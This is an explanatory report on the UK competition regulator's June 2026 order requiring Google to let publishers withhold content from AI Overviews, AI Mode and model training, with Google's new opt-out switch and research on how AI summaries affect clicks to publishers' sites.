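# How publishers and search specialists reacted to the UK's June 2026 order on Google's AI search features

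## What the CMA ordered, and the choice publishers faced before

On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of the AI features in Google Search without dropping out of the ordinary results. The best known is AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many results pages. Another is AI Mode, a conversational search that answers at greater length. The order's legal name is the publisher conduct requirement, though the press often calls it a ruling. The CMA announced it as a world first. The CMA uses "publisher" to mean anyone who makes content available on the web, including national newspapers, train-ticket retailers and people with recipe blogs.

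### What Google does with a page

Google's crawler, Googlebot, is a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds into an index. When somebody types a query, Google's ranking systems select and order the indexed pages that seem to answer it, and the reader sees a list of links. Most links have a snippet below them, a line or two of text that helps the reader decide whether to click. Clicks through to a publisher's site are called referral traffic, which publishers turn into money through advertising and subscriptions.

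Generative AI draws on the same copies. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), the January document containing the draft rule, lists three uses. Training builds a large general model, such as Google's Gemini, from enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further for a narrower job. (The models behind AI Overviews derive from the Gemini family.) Grounding happens when somebody asks a question. Google fetches relevant pages from its index and passes them to the model, which writes an answer based on them, with links to sources.

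Grounding is most directly connected with lost visits. Suppose a newspaper reports a court judgment at nine in the morning. A model Google trained last winter contains nothing about the judgment, so the report can reach an AI Overview at lunchtime only through grounding. Google told the CMA that AI Overviews and AI Mode rely heavily on grounding sources, and that their answers closely follow the snippets and links a search returns. A model working from training alone would often be out of date and prone to making things up.

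### Why a publisher could not leave only the AI part

Googlebot collects pages for ordinary search listings, AI features and model development at the same time, so a publisher could not block it for one purpose and allow it for another. In its guidance for site owners, *AI features and your website*, Google described AI as "integral to how Search functions" and pointed them to the existing search controls.

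The bluntest of those controls were blocking Googlebot in robots.txt, a text file in which a site gives instructions to crawlers, and putting a "noindex" tag on a page, which keeps it out of Google's index. Either step takes the page out of AI Overviews, and noindex takes it out of ordinary search too. Few businesses that depend on visits can do without search traffic. In the data the CMA examined from 13 news and press publishers, Google Search (including Google Discover, its feed of suggested articles) supplied 37% of online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. Google has objected to how the CMA calculated such percentages. But one publisher estimated in an internal document that losing all its unpaid search traffic would cost about £5 million a year in advertising and subscription revenue, and few firms seem likely to accept a loss of that kind to stay out of AI Overviews.

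The "nosnippet" tag looked more promising. A page that carries it stays in the ordinary results, and Google told the CMA that it does not use such pages to create AI Overviews. But the page also loses its snippet in the ordinary results, leaving readers little more than a headline to go on. Google's own research found that cutting the detail in this way reduced traffic to publishers by 45%. Google published that figure in February 2019, in a blog post calling for changes to the EU's copyright directive, when it had good reason to stress how much snippets helped publishers. The experiment also predates AI features in search, and the loss today could well be different. Still, the CMA only needed the loss to be large, and the evidence came from the company that now had the least interest in saying so. A related tag, "max-snippet", shortens the text instead of removing it, but it too applies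 to AI answers and ordinary listings together. Search Engine Journal, a trade title for people who work on search rankings, concluded that none of Google's controls cleanly separated the two.

The remaining option was Google-Extended, which many publishers might have taken for the answer from its name. It has no crawler of its own. It is a line in robots.txt that publishers use to tell Google what it may do with the pages Googlebot has copied. According to Google, it governs whether those pages help to improve the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, Google's AI service for software developers, and has no effect on a site's inclusion or ranking in search. It doesn't affect AI Overviews either. In documentation quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google says site owners who want to control their presence in search have to use other tools. A publisher could therefore use Google-Extended to keep its articles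 out of the Gemini assistant and still find them summarised above its own link in search.

Several publishers also told the CMA that they could not tell which Google products outside search the control covered. Google defined the control by naming products, which left it unclear whether products not yet launched would be covered.

### How the CMA got the power to intervene

The CMA made the order under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act lets the CMA designate a firm as having strategic market status in a digital activity if it finds that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance. Designation does not imply that the firm has broken competition law, but it allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, provided each one is proportionate and serves fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency.

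The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. The law firm Muckle LLP says the designation was based on Google's 90% share of UK searches. The CMA published a draft publisher rule on 28 January 2026, consulted on it, and imposed the final version on 3 June. It was the first conduct requirement the regulator had imposed.

The legal theory behind the opt-out resembles the old complaint about tying, where a seller makes customers take a second product to get the first. The Act lets the CMA stop a designated firm from requiring or encouraging people to use one of its products alongside another. The binding text, the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, places the opt-out under that power. On this view, publishers needed ordinary search and had to accept the AI features with it.

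The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant or Vertex AI. The rule still covers those two products because it applies to "Search Content", meaning whatever Google collects with its search crawler, in any generative AI product where Google uses it.

### The late addition of fine-tuning

Within search, the January draft gave publishers control only over grounding, not fine-tuning. Google had argued that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information rather than what current information to show, and so doesn't create a substitute for any website. It also said that the same fine-tuned models help it interpret queries and rank pages. It warned that a publisher that withheld its content might therefore be ranked wrongly in ordinary results, and that separating the two uses could require maintaining duplicate models.

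Many respondents to the consultation disagreed. They said Google could get round an opt-out by fine-tuning on the articles it could no longer use for grounding, and that publishers would have less bargaining power if Google could fine-tune on their work regardless. The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), accepts both points.

The strength of the first argument depends on the content. It is weak for the morning's court report, because Google itself says that a model without grounding goes out of date. It is much stronger for a recipe or a guide to descaling a kettle, which will be as useful in three years as it is now. The bargaining argument holds for both kinds, because it requires only that the content be worth something to Google.

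Google later confirmed that it could keep withheld content out of further fine-tuning. It could not remove what was already in the models, and the CMA did not ask it to, so opting out protects only content Google has not yet used. Google's wording is also slightly narrower than the rule's. Its confirmation concerned models used "exclusively" to generate answers in AI search features, while the rule covers any model that generates those answers. If one model both writes answers and ranks pages, the rule would cover it but Google's confirmation would not. The published decision redacts some passages that might have settled the matter.

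### What Google has to do

The rule itself is short, and much of the practical detail is in the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*. Google may depart from the notes if it can show the CMA that its approach still complies with the rule.

Under paragraph 3, Google must give publishers effective controls to withhold their content from training (which includes fine-tuning) and from grounding, both inside and outside search. The CMA expects Google to build most of these controls from Google-Extended and to add a separate one for grounding inside search. Google began testing that control the same day, as a switch in Search Console, its free service for site owners.

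| Use of a publisher's content | Control before the rule | Control the CMA expects |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode | None without losing snippets or leaving search | A separate control, by directory and by page |
| Fine-tuning the models behind those answers | None designed for it | Google-Extended |
| Training Gemini models | Google-Extended | Google-Extended |
| Grounding answers in the Gemini assistant and Vertex AI | Google-Extended | Google-Extended, with a clearer scope |

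Because Google-Extended is a single switch, a publisher cannot refuse training and still be available as a source in the Gemini assistant. Google opposed separate switches, saying they would let publishers free-ride by taking traffic from grounded answers while refusing the training that makes the product possible. The CMA saw no evidence that it needed to require separate switches.

Paragraph 4 requires the control over grounding inside search to work for a directory (one folder of a site, such as its recipes) and for a single page. A newspaper might allow its general news in AI Overviews but keep its paid-for investigations out, or it might withdraw one article on a subject where a garbled summary would damage its reputation. Google objected that page-level control would mean constant re-crawling. The CMA had seen no evidence of that, and pointed out that Google already offers page-by-page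 control elsewhere. The draft mentioned the directory and page levels only in the accompanying notes, but the final version includes them in the rule itself.

Paragraph 5 requires Google to extend the controls as its AI products change. The CMA wants Google to define the controls by what a service does, so that they cover any service that produces a substantial amount of AI output from search content, whatever its name. The paragraph also bars Google from obtaining withheld content by other means. Google would breach this rule if it knowingly paid a third party to crawl the site of a publisher that has opted out, but not if it took the same articles from an open-source dataset whose makers had obtained them legally. This leaves a gap, because a publisher may not know which datasets hold its work, and people often disagree about whether a dataset's makers gathered it lawfully. The CMA responded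 that such datasets are available to anyone.

Paragraph 6 requires Google to explain, in language publishers can understand, how it uses their content for training and grounding and what each control does. Google may leave out commercial information whose release could significantly harm its legitimate interests, but it must tell the CMA what it left out and why. The CMA says the chance that a disclosure will lead a publisher to opt out does not count as such harm.

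Paragraph 7 requires Google to give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI search features. According to the notes, these should include impressions (how often a publisher's content appeared), clicks, and the click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions). Google must report these figures separately from ordinary search, but it may combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA also expects publishers to have a way to recognise visits that came from an AI answer, so that they can check in their own analytics whether those visitors stay, subscribe or leave at once.

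The attribution requirement in paragraph 8 is looser. Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit content clearly and accurately and to give readers a clear way to reach it, but may weigh this against the reader's experience, the look of the page and the variety of sources. It must also explain how it checks its answers for factual accuracy. The draft notes would have required a clear route to any source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. The CMA dropped the phrase as ambiguous and technically hard to apply. That is reasonable, but it leaves a publisher with weaker grounds for complaint when its work appears without a link.

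Last, paragraph 9 forbids Google from penalising a publisher for opting out, for example by pushing it down the ordinary results. According to the notes, opting out should not cost a publisher its snippets either. This addresses the nosnippet problem, and most of the rule's value depends on it. But the wording on display became narrower between January and June. The draft barred Google from showing opted-out content differently in ordinary results, and its notes covered any change in presentation that *could* reduce clicks. The final notes cover adverse changes whose *purpose* is to treat that content differently because of the opt-out. The CMA also accepts that Google may be unable to prevent every indirect effect on its ranking system. A publisher that slips down the results after opting out would therefore not know whether Google intended it, and only Google's internal records are likely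 to show that. Google remains free to advertise the benefits of staying in and to negotiate deals with publishers over their use of the controls.

### Where it applies, and from when

Paragraphs 3 to 8 apply to AI output shown to people in the UK, whatever country the publisher is in, and the CMA thinks Google can reasonably rely on the location a device reports. The CMA included foreign publishers partly to keep competition even, because readers might otherwise move from publishers that had withdrawn to foreign rivals that could not. A British newspaper cannot use the rule to keep its articles out of AI Overviews in New York, and this limit matters a good deal for some British titles. According to the CMA's footnotes, the Guardian earns 38% of its revenue overseas and the Independent earns about a quarter of its revenue in the United States. Google may choose to apply the controls more widely.

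The CMA added the ban on retaliation without this limit because publishers might fear that Google would punish them for opting out in the UK by demoting them in other countries.

Most of the duties came into force on 3 December 2026, six months after the CMA's notice. On 30 November, Dobler (2026), in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*, told German site owners to check their UK share in Search Console before the deadline. Google must provide page-level control by 3 March 2027, nine months after the notice. The rule runs until 10 October 2030, when Google's designation ends, unless the CMA changes or revokes it sooner. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act allows a fine of up to 10% of the firm's worldwide turnover for a breach.

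## Google: a new control for website owners

Google responded on the day of the order with a blog post called *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade site, names its author as Mrinalini Loew, general manager of Google Search Ecosystem. Much of the post promotes the AI features. Google wrote that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion, and that people were more satisfied with search and using it more often. It said both features help people "find and visit great websites" and listed recent changes intended to encourage clicks, including more links inside the AI answers, previews of the linked sites, and Preferred Sources, which lets readers pick the sites they want to see more prominently.

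The user numbers don't measure how many of those people went on to visit a publisher's site, and the post doesn't include that figure.

Google presented the new control as a response to what publishers and creators had told it, and mentioned that it was also talking to regulators, including the CMA. It did not mention that the CMA had just required such a control.

According to PPC Land, Google first said it was exploring an opt-out in January 2026, when the CMA published its draft rule. On 11 February a senior Google executive told a conference in London that building one was a "huge engineering project", because the opt-out had to remove pages from AI answers while keeping their place in the ordinary results. Two weeks later, Google called the CMA's proposal achievable in its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026). It said it had discussed the proposal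 with publishers and could see how it might be useful to them. On 18 March Google (2026) announced that it was developing a way for sites to "specifically opt-out of generative AI features in Search", but gave no date.

So Google did consult publishers, but about a measure the regulator had drafted. In its final decision, the CMA cited the March announcement as a sign that the work on the control was unlikely to be very onerous.

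### Where the link with lost traffic came from

Google says in the June post, almost as a warning, that a site that opts out will get neither visits nor impressions from its AI features. It does not concede in the post that these features have reduced visits to publishers' sites, and it does not offer the switch as a way to regain them.

The idea that the change eases worries about traffic came largely from the press. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Google Lets Websites Opt Out of AI Search Results* that AI summaries reduce site owners' traffic and advertising revenue, and that publishers had wanted a way out, "and now Google is stepping up". Mitchell also wrongly told readers to opt out through robots.txt or HTML tags, so the article is useful only as an example of the coverage. PPC Land reported Google's claims alongside research linking AI Overviews to fewer clicks. The CMA also hopes that,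 among other benefits, publishers will keep the visits they need to make money from their content.

In its February submission to the CMA, Google disputed claims that recent innovations in search had harmed publishers, and blamed falling traffic on older changes in how people get their news. It argued that readers had been moving to social media for over a decade, and that the share of UK adults using TikTok for news had risen from 1% in 2020 to 11%. Google also cited a 2016 European Commission survey in which 47% of UK users who read news through aggregators, social media and search engines did not click through to the articles. AI Overviews reached the UK only in September 2024, and AI Mode in July 2025. Google added that the total number of unpaid clicks it sends to publishers had not materially changed, and that AI Overviews bring "higher quality clicks".

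The dates show that something else started the decline, but AI Overviews could still have made it worse. Total clicks can also stay steady while some publishers lose heavily, particularly if clicks are spreading across more sites, as Google said they were. Google's stronger objection was that the CMA had used 13 news and press publishers to represent everyone with a website. The CMA did not gather more evidence on this. It reasoned that the benefits it had not quantified were larger than any overestimate in those it had.

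### How the switch works

The switch is in Search Console, under Settings, on a page headed "Search generative AI". It applies to a "property", a site or part of a site that an owner has registered in Search Console. A property can be a whole domain such as example.co.uk, a subdomain such as blog.example.co.uk, or all the addresses that start the same way, such as those in a site's recipe folder.

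The help page, Google's *Search generative AI control*, lists three settings:

- **Include** lets the site appear in the AI features and help ground their answers. This is the default, so an owner who does nothing stays in.
- **Exclude** takes the site out.
- **Inherit** makes a property follow the nearest larger property whose owner has made a choice. It is the default for any property that sits inside another.

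If a newspaper excludes its whole domain, a recipe folder registered as a separate property is excluded too, unless someone sets that folder to "include". This is convenient for a large site, which can make one decision and then add exceptions, but an old folder setting can override a new domain-wide one without anyone noticing. In October, *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google had added information to the settings page about when a smaller property overrides the larger one.

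After an owner chooses "exclude", Google stops linking to the site in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, and stops using the site's pages to generate answers there. Google says this generally happens within one or two days, though stored copies may make some content take longer to disappear. 9to5Google noted that the site stays in the ordinary results and the Discover feed. The switch doesn't cover the Gemini app.

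Google warns that even if a site opts out, content from other sites will still be available to the AI features and "may appear similar to yours". If a newspaper breaks a story and opts out, an AI Overview could therefore still tell that story using a rival's rewrite. Google may also keep using an excluded site's pages to help its search systems understand the language of queries and of the web.

The switch does not affect AI training. For control over training, Google refers site owners to Google-Extended, which it now says can limit training of the models behind its AI search features. A publisher that wants to refuse both grounding and training has to use both controls.

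Google promised in the June post that the switch "will not be used as a ranking signal" for results outside the AI features. It adds on its help page that the switch won't affect whether a site is included in other parts of search. But it can be hard to tell what counts as another part. For example, Google has long shown Top Stories, a row of news articles, among the ordinary results, and now sometimes places it inside an AI Overview. Search Engine Journal quoted Shehata, of the search analytics company NewzDash, as saying that opting out "will likely remove publishers from Top Stories inside AI Overviews". He also found that Google did not show the row inside an AI Overview and the standalone row together. If he is right on both points, a publisher that opts out could lose its place in Top Stories altogether for some searches. Google has not confirmed his reading.

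He also found that Google did not show this row and the standalone Top Stories row together. If he is right on both points, a publisher that opts out could lose its place in Top Stories altogether for some searches. Google has not confirmed his reading.

### From a UK test to every website

Google first offered the control to a small group of site owners in the UK. According to Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about search, it initially seemed to appear only for addresses ending in .co.uk. Owners in the group could choose a setting straight away, but Google did not act on it until 17 June. By early August, site owners in the United States were also reporting the control, according to the marketing agency Herdl. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) quotes Google's notice that the control had reached "all websites worldwide" as of 31 August.

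The CMA's rule protects content only in AI answers shown to people in the UK, but Google's help page sets no such limit on exclusion. A British newspaper that opts out therefore appears to leave AI Overviews in New York as well as in London. That is more protection than the CMA required, but it also means that a paper with many American readers can't use the switch to withdraw only in the UK.

### Which duties the switch met

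Google's switch gave website owners control over grounding in search well before the 3 December deadline. It may also have met the requirement for control by directory. According to the help page, owners can choose a separate setting for any folder registered as a property, although PPC Land described the switch as working only for whole domains. Setting each folder separately could be slow on a big site, and the CMA requires the grounding controls to be efficient as well as effective.

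Google postponed control over individual pages, which the CMA requires by 3 March 2027. The performance reports launched alongside the switch showed impressions but not clicks, so they did not meet the duty to provide engagement figures. Google also did not explain in its June post how it checks AI answers for accuracy, another duty that took effect in December. Its first compliance report to the CMA is due by 3 January 2027.

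### What Google told the CMA about links and fine-tuning

In June Google counted extra links in AI answers as an improvement, but in February it had warned the CMA that "excessive attribution of lots of sources" might make search worse for users. It was objecting to draft wording about sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google said that to be sure of complying, it would have to show dozens of sources that might be irrelevant or unreliable. It argued that readers would then trust the links less and publishers could get fewer visits.

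Google gave the example of someone asking for the population of London. Its system might fetch pages about the Londons in England and Canada, determine that the person meant the English city, and discard the Canadian pages. The discarded pages would still have "contributed" to the answer in a loose sense.

Google's two positions are compatible, since a few well-chosen links could draw more clicks than a long list. But Google supported the warning with reasoning and no measurements, and the London example is weak because few people would say that a page the system discarded had made a *significant* contribution. The wording is much harder to apply when an answer combines small pieces from ten pages.

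Google also argued that a rule on attribution was unnecessary, because publishers who got too little credit would opt out and Google would lose their content. That argument holds only if publishers can realistically opt out, and some respondents told the CMA that AI Overviews were too prominent for that. The CMA kept the attribution duty, citing Google's scale and how quickly the features change. However, it dropped the phrase "significant contribution" and accepted that people can legitimately disagree about design.

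Google told the CMA that a control over fine-tuning would be "disconnected from concerns about traffic substitution", meaning the worry that people read the AI answer instead of visiting the site. The CMA relied on the bargaining and circumvention arguments from the consultation and did not try to show that fine-tuning directly reduces visits. Google's objection doesn't address the bargaining argument.

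Google had also said the control would damage innovation. The CMA judged the extra costs likely to be modest, because Google-Extended already covered training and some of the engineering would overlap with work on the grounding control. The CMA also thought Google's huge index and its ability to pay for content would limit any loss of quality. Google later told the CMA it did not expect to need to build an additional control.

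Google's warning that withholding content from fine-tuning could hurt a site's ranking still matters to a publisher choosing its settings. The June promise covers only the Search Console switch, which doesn't restrict training. Google says Google-Extended isn't a ranking signal either, but that wouldn't rule out the kind of indirect effect it described. The risk is probably small if Google applies the opt-out only to models used solely to write AI answers, as its later confirmation to the CMA implied. The CMA thought the risk could be mitigated.

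### The response from CCIA UK

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Google, also responded on 3 June. In the statement from CCIA (2026), Matthew Sinclair, head of the association's London office, said that the new controls "continue the longstanding work responsible AI developers have done" to give rights holders a say over their content. He did not attack the order, but he urged the CMA to strike the right balance and provide a stable regulatory environment so that the government could meet its AI ambitions.

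Sinclair's description fits Google-Extended, which dates from 2023. It fits AI Overviews less well, because UK publishers couldn't opt out of the feature without damaging their ordinary search listings until 21 months after its launch, and only after the CMA had drafted a rule. During the consultation the association had been more critical, and had raised concerns about compliance costs and Google's incentive to keep innovating. The CMA partly addressed the concern about costs by letting Google move from six-monthly to annual reports after the first year, if the CMA is generally satisfied with its compliance.

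## Whether opting out would bring readers back

While the CMA was preparing the rule, two publishers told it that a choice over AI Overviews would help them improve their traffic. Researchers have good evidence that the summaries take visits away from sites, but a site that opts out won't necessarily get those visits back, because Google can still show a summary that draws on other sites.

### What people click when a summary appears

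The most quoted figures come from *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, published in July 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pew got them. Software on the devices of 900 US adults recorded their web browsing in March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google results pages. In April the researchers loaded those results pages again to see which had an AI Overview, then checked where each person had gone next.

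About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. When one appeared, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when none did. They clicked a link inside the Overview on 1% of visits. They were also more likely to stop browsing when an Overview appeared (26% against 16%).

The gap in clicks could reflect the kind of search on which Google shows AI Overviews. Someone who types a full question may want a single fact and might not have clicked on anything anyway. Chapekis and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that adjusted for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits, and the gap remained. For the shortest and simplest searches, the odds of a click were about half as high with an AI Overview as without one, and the difference was smaller for longer searches. But the model couldn't adjust for some factors, such as how easy the question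 was to answer, and the researchers make no claim about cause.

The study has smaller problems too. Some people may have seen a different page in March from the one the researchers loaded in April. The researchers also matched clicks only to the first three links in each summary, so the 1% figure may be a little low.

An experiment gets round the problem of cause. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used the Chrome browser on a desktop computer, and had them install an extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. They assigned people to groups at random. In one group, 396 people saw Google as usual. In another, of 374 people, the extension deleted every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in these two groups didn't notice any change or weren't sure. (The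 extension sent the rest to AI Mode, but so many of them dropped out or found ways round it that the authors treat those results as exploratory.)

On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw the summary clicked 0.38 outside links per search, and people who didn't see it clicked 0.61. That is a fall of 38%, which was revised to 39.8% in June, according to PPC Land. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with the summary and 54% without it. On searches that didn't trigger a summary, the two groups behaved almost identically, as one would expect if the summary caused the difference.

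The loss came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. In those searches, people clicked 0.32 outside links per search with the summary and 0.60 without it. When the summary was lower down, hiding it made no difference to clicks. Google doesn't choose the position at random, though, so the searches with a lower summary may have been different in other ways.

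This is the best public evidence on cause, but the participants were American desktop users recruited through an online survey platform and screened for regular browsing. People on phones may behave differently. The 38% fall also applies only to searches with a summary, which were 42% of the total. Across all the searches, the figures imply a loss of roughly 15%.

The CMA has seen a randomised trial that Google ran. Like the independent experiment, it showed that clicks to publishers' sites fell when Google displayed an AI Overview on a search that would normally trigger one. The CMA redacted the size of the fall and something the trial had not taken into account, so outsiders can't compare the result with the other studies.

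### Google's reply

Google told the CMA in February that it thinks the total number of clicks it sends to publishers is stable and that AI Overviews bring better ones. The total could hold steady even if each summary reduces clicks, provided that people search more often. Agarwal and Sen checked for this and found that both groups made about the same number of searches. But their experiment lasted only two weeks, so it could easily miss a habit that builds up over a year or more.

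Agarwal and Sen also tested Google's claim about quality. They report in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that visitors who had seen AI Overviews stayed on publishers' sites no longer than other visitors and were no less likely to leave at once. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim, though these measures don't capture how many visitors subscribe, which a publisher might care about more.

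### Where the 79% figure came from

A much larger figure, 79%, has circulated since the summer of 2025. Foxglove, a British non-profit that campaigns and litigates over technology, commissioned a study from the search analytics company Authoritas and, with two other groups, used it in a complaint to the CMA and the European Commission. In the headline of *REVEALED* (2025), Foxglove accused Google of "pinching 79% of traffic from real journalists", but in the text it wrote that news publishers *could* lose that share of their visits from people searching for news.

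The 79% figure is an estimate of the share of clicks a publisher could lose on a single search when an AI Overview pushes its link down the page. It does not measure the loss in a site's total traffic or in its total visits from Google.

Authoritas tested 3,500 search terms based on a week of stories from mainstream UK publishers in April 2025 (Brooker, 2025, *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds*). Only 12.2% of the terms produced an AI Overview. When one appeared, the estimated click-through rate fell by 47.5% on desktop and 37.7% on mobile. If every term normally brought in the same number of clicks, a publisher would lose about 6% of its clicks across all the terms at the desktop average, and under 10% even if each summary reduced clicks by 79%.

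Authoritas had some click data from its clients but said it had to rely on estimates because Google wouldn't share detailed figures. The estimates used common industry assumptions, for example that links higher on the page get more clicks. Foxglove's complaint, *Google's Interference with Freedom of Speech and Consumer Access to News* (2025), reports that an AI Overview on a current news story pushed the top ordinary link down by an average of 392 pixels, about a third of a desktop page. Google called the study "inaccurate and based on flawed assumptions and analysis", and said the search terms didn't represent everything that brings people to news sites.

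That criticism is fair if the 79% is meant to describe a publisher's whole traffic. The average losses are more believable because they are not far from what Agarwal and Sen later found by experiment.

### From one search to a whole site

Carly Steven, who was in charge of search at Mail Online, told the journalism trade title Press Gazette that one search term for which the site ranked first in the United States brought in about 6,000 clicks before an AI Overview appeared and 100 afterwards. A single term is weak evidence, but the Mail also ran a wider test. According to Foxglove's complaint, the Mail's click-through rate was 43.9% lower on desktop and 32.5% lower on mobile even when its link came first inside the AI Overview.

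Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026), a press release from a company that sells search marketing software, reports a 58% loss of clicks for the top-ranking page. Ahrefs compared click-through rates for 300,000 search terms in December 2023 and December 2025. Other changes to Google's results pages over those two years may explain part of the fall. The figure is also for the top link, which lost more clicks than any other in Agarwal and Sen's experiment when the summary was at the top of the page.

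None of these percentages measures the effect on a publisher as a whole, as the media research firm Enders Analysis pointed out in *Publishers' (in)visibility problem* (2025). Enders found that AI Overviews affected about a third of the search terms that mattered to the Sun and the Mirror, but it put the commercial impact in the low single digits. Press Gazette quoted the firm's explanation that the overall loss is "a percentage of a percentage of a percentage". For example, if a newspaper gets 30% of its visits from search, a third of those searches produce a summary, and the summaries reduce clicks from those searches by 40%, the newspaper loses 4% of its visits.

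That estimate is from July 2025, and AI Overviews have probably become more common since. Enders was more worried that fewer people would come across a newspaper for the first time and go on to subscribe. A small fall in visits today could therefore cost newspapers more in lost subscriptions later.

Wikipedia is the best source for a measured loss on a real site, because it publishes data on how readers reach its articles. Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, but not to Germany or France until the following year or later. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this gap to compare search engine visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French. By the end of 2024, English visits had fallen by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative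 to French. The paper estimates the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

This is much smaller than the 38% from the experiment, but the two figures measure different things. The Wikipedia figure is an average that includes visits no summary could have affected, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries on only some searches. The Wikipedia method also has a weakness that the experiment doesn't. Something else, such as English speakers taking up chatbots faster, might have reduced English traffic in the same months.

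Wikipedia is among the sources AI Overviews cite most often, so if links in the summaries could make up for lost clicks, one would expect to see it there. Reddit may be an exception. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention another study in which commenting on Reddit rose after AI Overviews arrived, perhaps because the summaries link to it so often. A site in that position could well be worse off if it opted out.

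### What a site gets by leaving alone

All of these studies compare what happens with summaries to what happens without them. But Google's switch only lets a publisher choose whether its own pages appear in the summary, and people see the summary either way.

At Pew's rates, 1,000 searches without a summary lead to about 150 clicks on ordinary results. With a summary, they lead to about 80 clicks on ordinary results and 10 on links in the summary. A site that gets a tenth of each kind of click would therefore get about 15 clicks without summaries and 9 with them.

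| For every 1,000 searches | Clicks to all sites | Clicks to this site |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 150 | 15 |
| Summary, and the site stays in | 90 | 9 |
| Summary, and only this site leaves | 90 | 8 |

If the site opts out, it loses its one click from the summary and does not regain the six clicks it lost when the summary appeared.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the summary causes the whole gap Pew found, which Pew does not claim. It also assumes that the summary satisfies readers just as well without the site, that other sites get the clicks it loses, and that the site keeps its place in the ordinary results. Some people who would have clicked the site's link in the summary might click its ordinary link instead, in which case the site would lose even fewer clicks by opting out.

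The example does support one part of the CMA's case, its January argument that people still relied heavily on the ordinary results, even on pages with a summary, so publishers would lose less by leaving. Some respondents to the consultation had feared that AI Overviews had become too prominent for publishers to leave. In the example, the site loses one click in nine. In their ProMarket article, Agarwal and Sen say that links in summaries produced about 8% of all clicks, a similar share. They also say that a publisher is unlikely to receive any traffic when there is a summary, whether it opts in or out. That is too strong, since people in their own experiment still clicked 0.38 outside links per search.

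But even if opting out does a publisher little harm, it won't necessarily bring readers back. Clicks would climb back towards 150 only if the summary disappeared or became so bad that people stopped relying on it.

In the example, removing the summary from all 1,000 searches would add 70 ordinary clicks, while a site that opts out loses its share of the summary's 10 clicks. If the site gets the same share of both kinds of click, it breaks even when its departure removes the summary from one search in seven. A site that gets a larger share of the summary's clicks than of the ordinary ones needs the summary to disappear more often. If it gets a fifth of the summary's clicks and a tenth of the ordinary ones, it breaks even at two searches in seven.

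Opting out seems unlikely to bring readers back to most pages, because plenty of other pages can answer a common question. If a cookery site withdraws its guide to poaching an egg, for example, Google can still use thousands of others. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Google says its summaries draw on the top web results, so the next few pages in the ranking could presumably replace one that opts out.

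Opting out might bring readers back when a publisher has material that nobody else has, such as its own measurements in a product review or a report of a council meeting that no other journalist attended. One publisher told the CMA that it would use the controls to hold back its higher-value content, which makes sense for this reason. But the advantage may last only until a rival rewrites the material.

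The CMA expected Google's huge index to keep the summaries useful even if some publishers opted out. If Google can find similar content elsewhere, a site that opts out on its own is unlikely to regain much of its lost traffic, because the summary will still appear. The CMA nonetheless lists better click-through rates among the possible benefits of opting out.

### What changes if many sites leave

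If enough good sources left at once, Google might have to drop the summary or write a worse one. Agarwal and Sen accept, as a conjecture, that AI answers could get worse if many high-quality publishers withdrew.

Each publisher has a reason to let the others opt out first. Suppose that sites that together get half of the clicks opt out, while the site in the earlier example, with a tenth of the clicks, stays. If the summary survives, the remaining sites divide its 10 clicks among themselves. The site that stays gets two of them instead of one, for a total of 10 clicks, while a site of the same size that left gets 8. If the summary disappears, both get 15. In either case, the site that stays does at least as well as the one that leaves, as long as its own decision doesn't determine whether the summary survives. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and it gets worse as more sites leave,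 because the reward for staying grows.

A few very large publishers might escape this logic on subjects where they supply most of the original material. A small site can't.

In November 2024 Google began testing in Europe what happens when it removes certain press publications from Search, Discover and Google News for some users. According to Foxglove's complaint, the number of daily users fell by 0.8% and Google's advertising revenue didn't change. The complainants objected that the test covered only 1% of users and ignored other ways news is valuable to Google, such as in training its models. The test also doesn't show whether AI Overviews would get worse without news publishers, but it does suggest that Google could do without many of them, at least for a while.

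Agarwal and Sen conclude that opt-outs give publishers control but are not enough if the main concern is lost traffic. They suggest changing the results page, for example by making source links much more prominent. Given their finding about position, moving the summary further down might also help, but only an experiment that randomly varied the position could confirm this.

### How a publisher could find out

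Now that the opt-out switch works, publishers can measure what happens when they use it. One publisher had told the CMA that it wanted to test how AI Overviews affect its traffic and subscriptions and adjust its settings accordingly.

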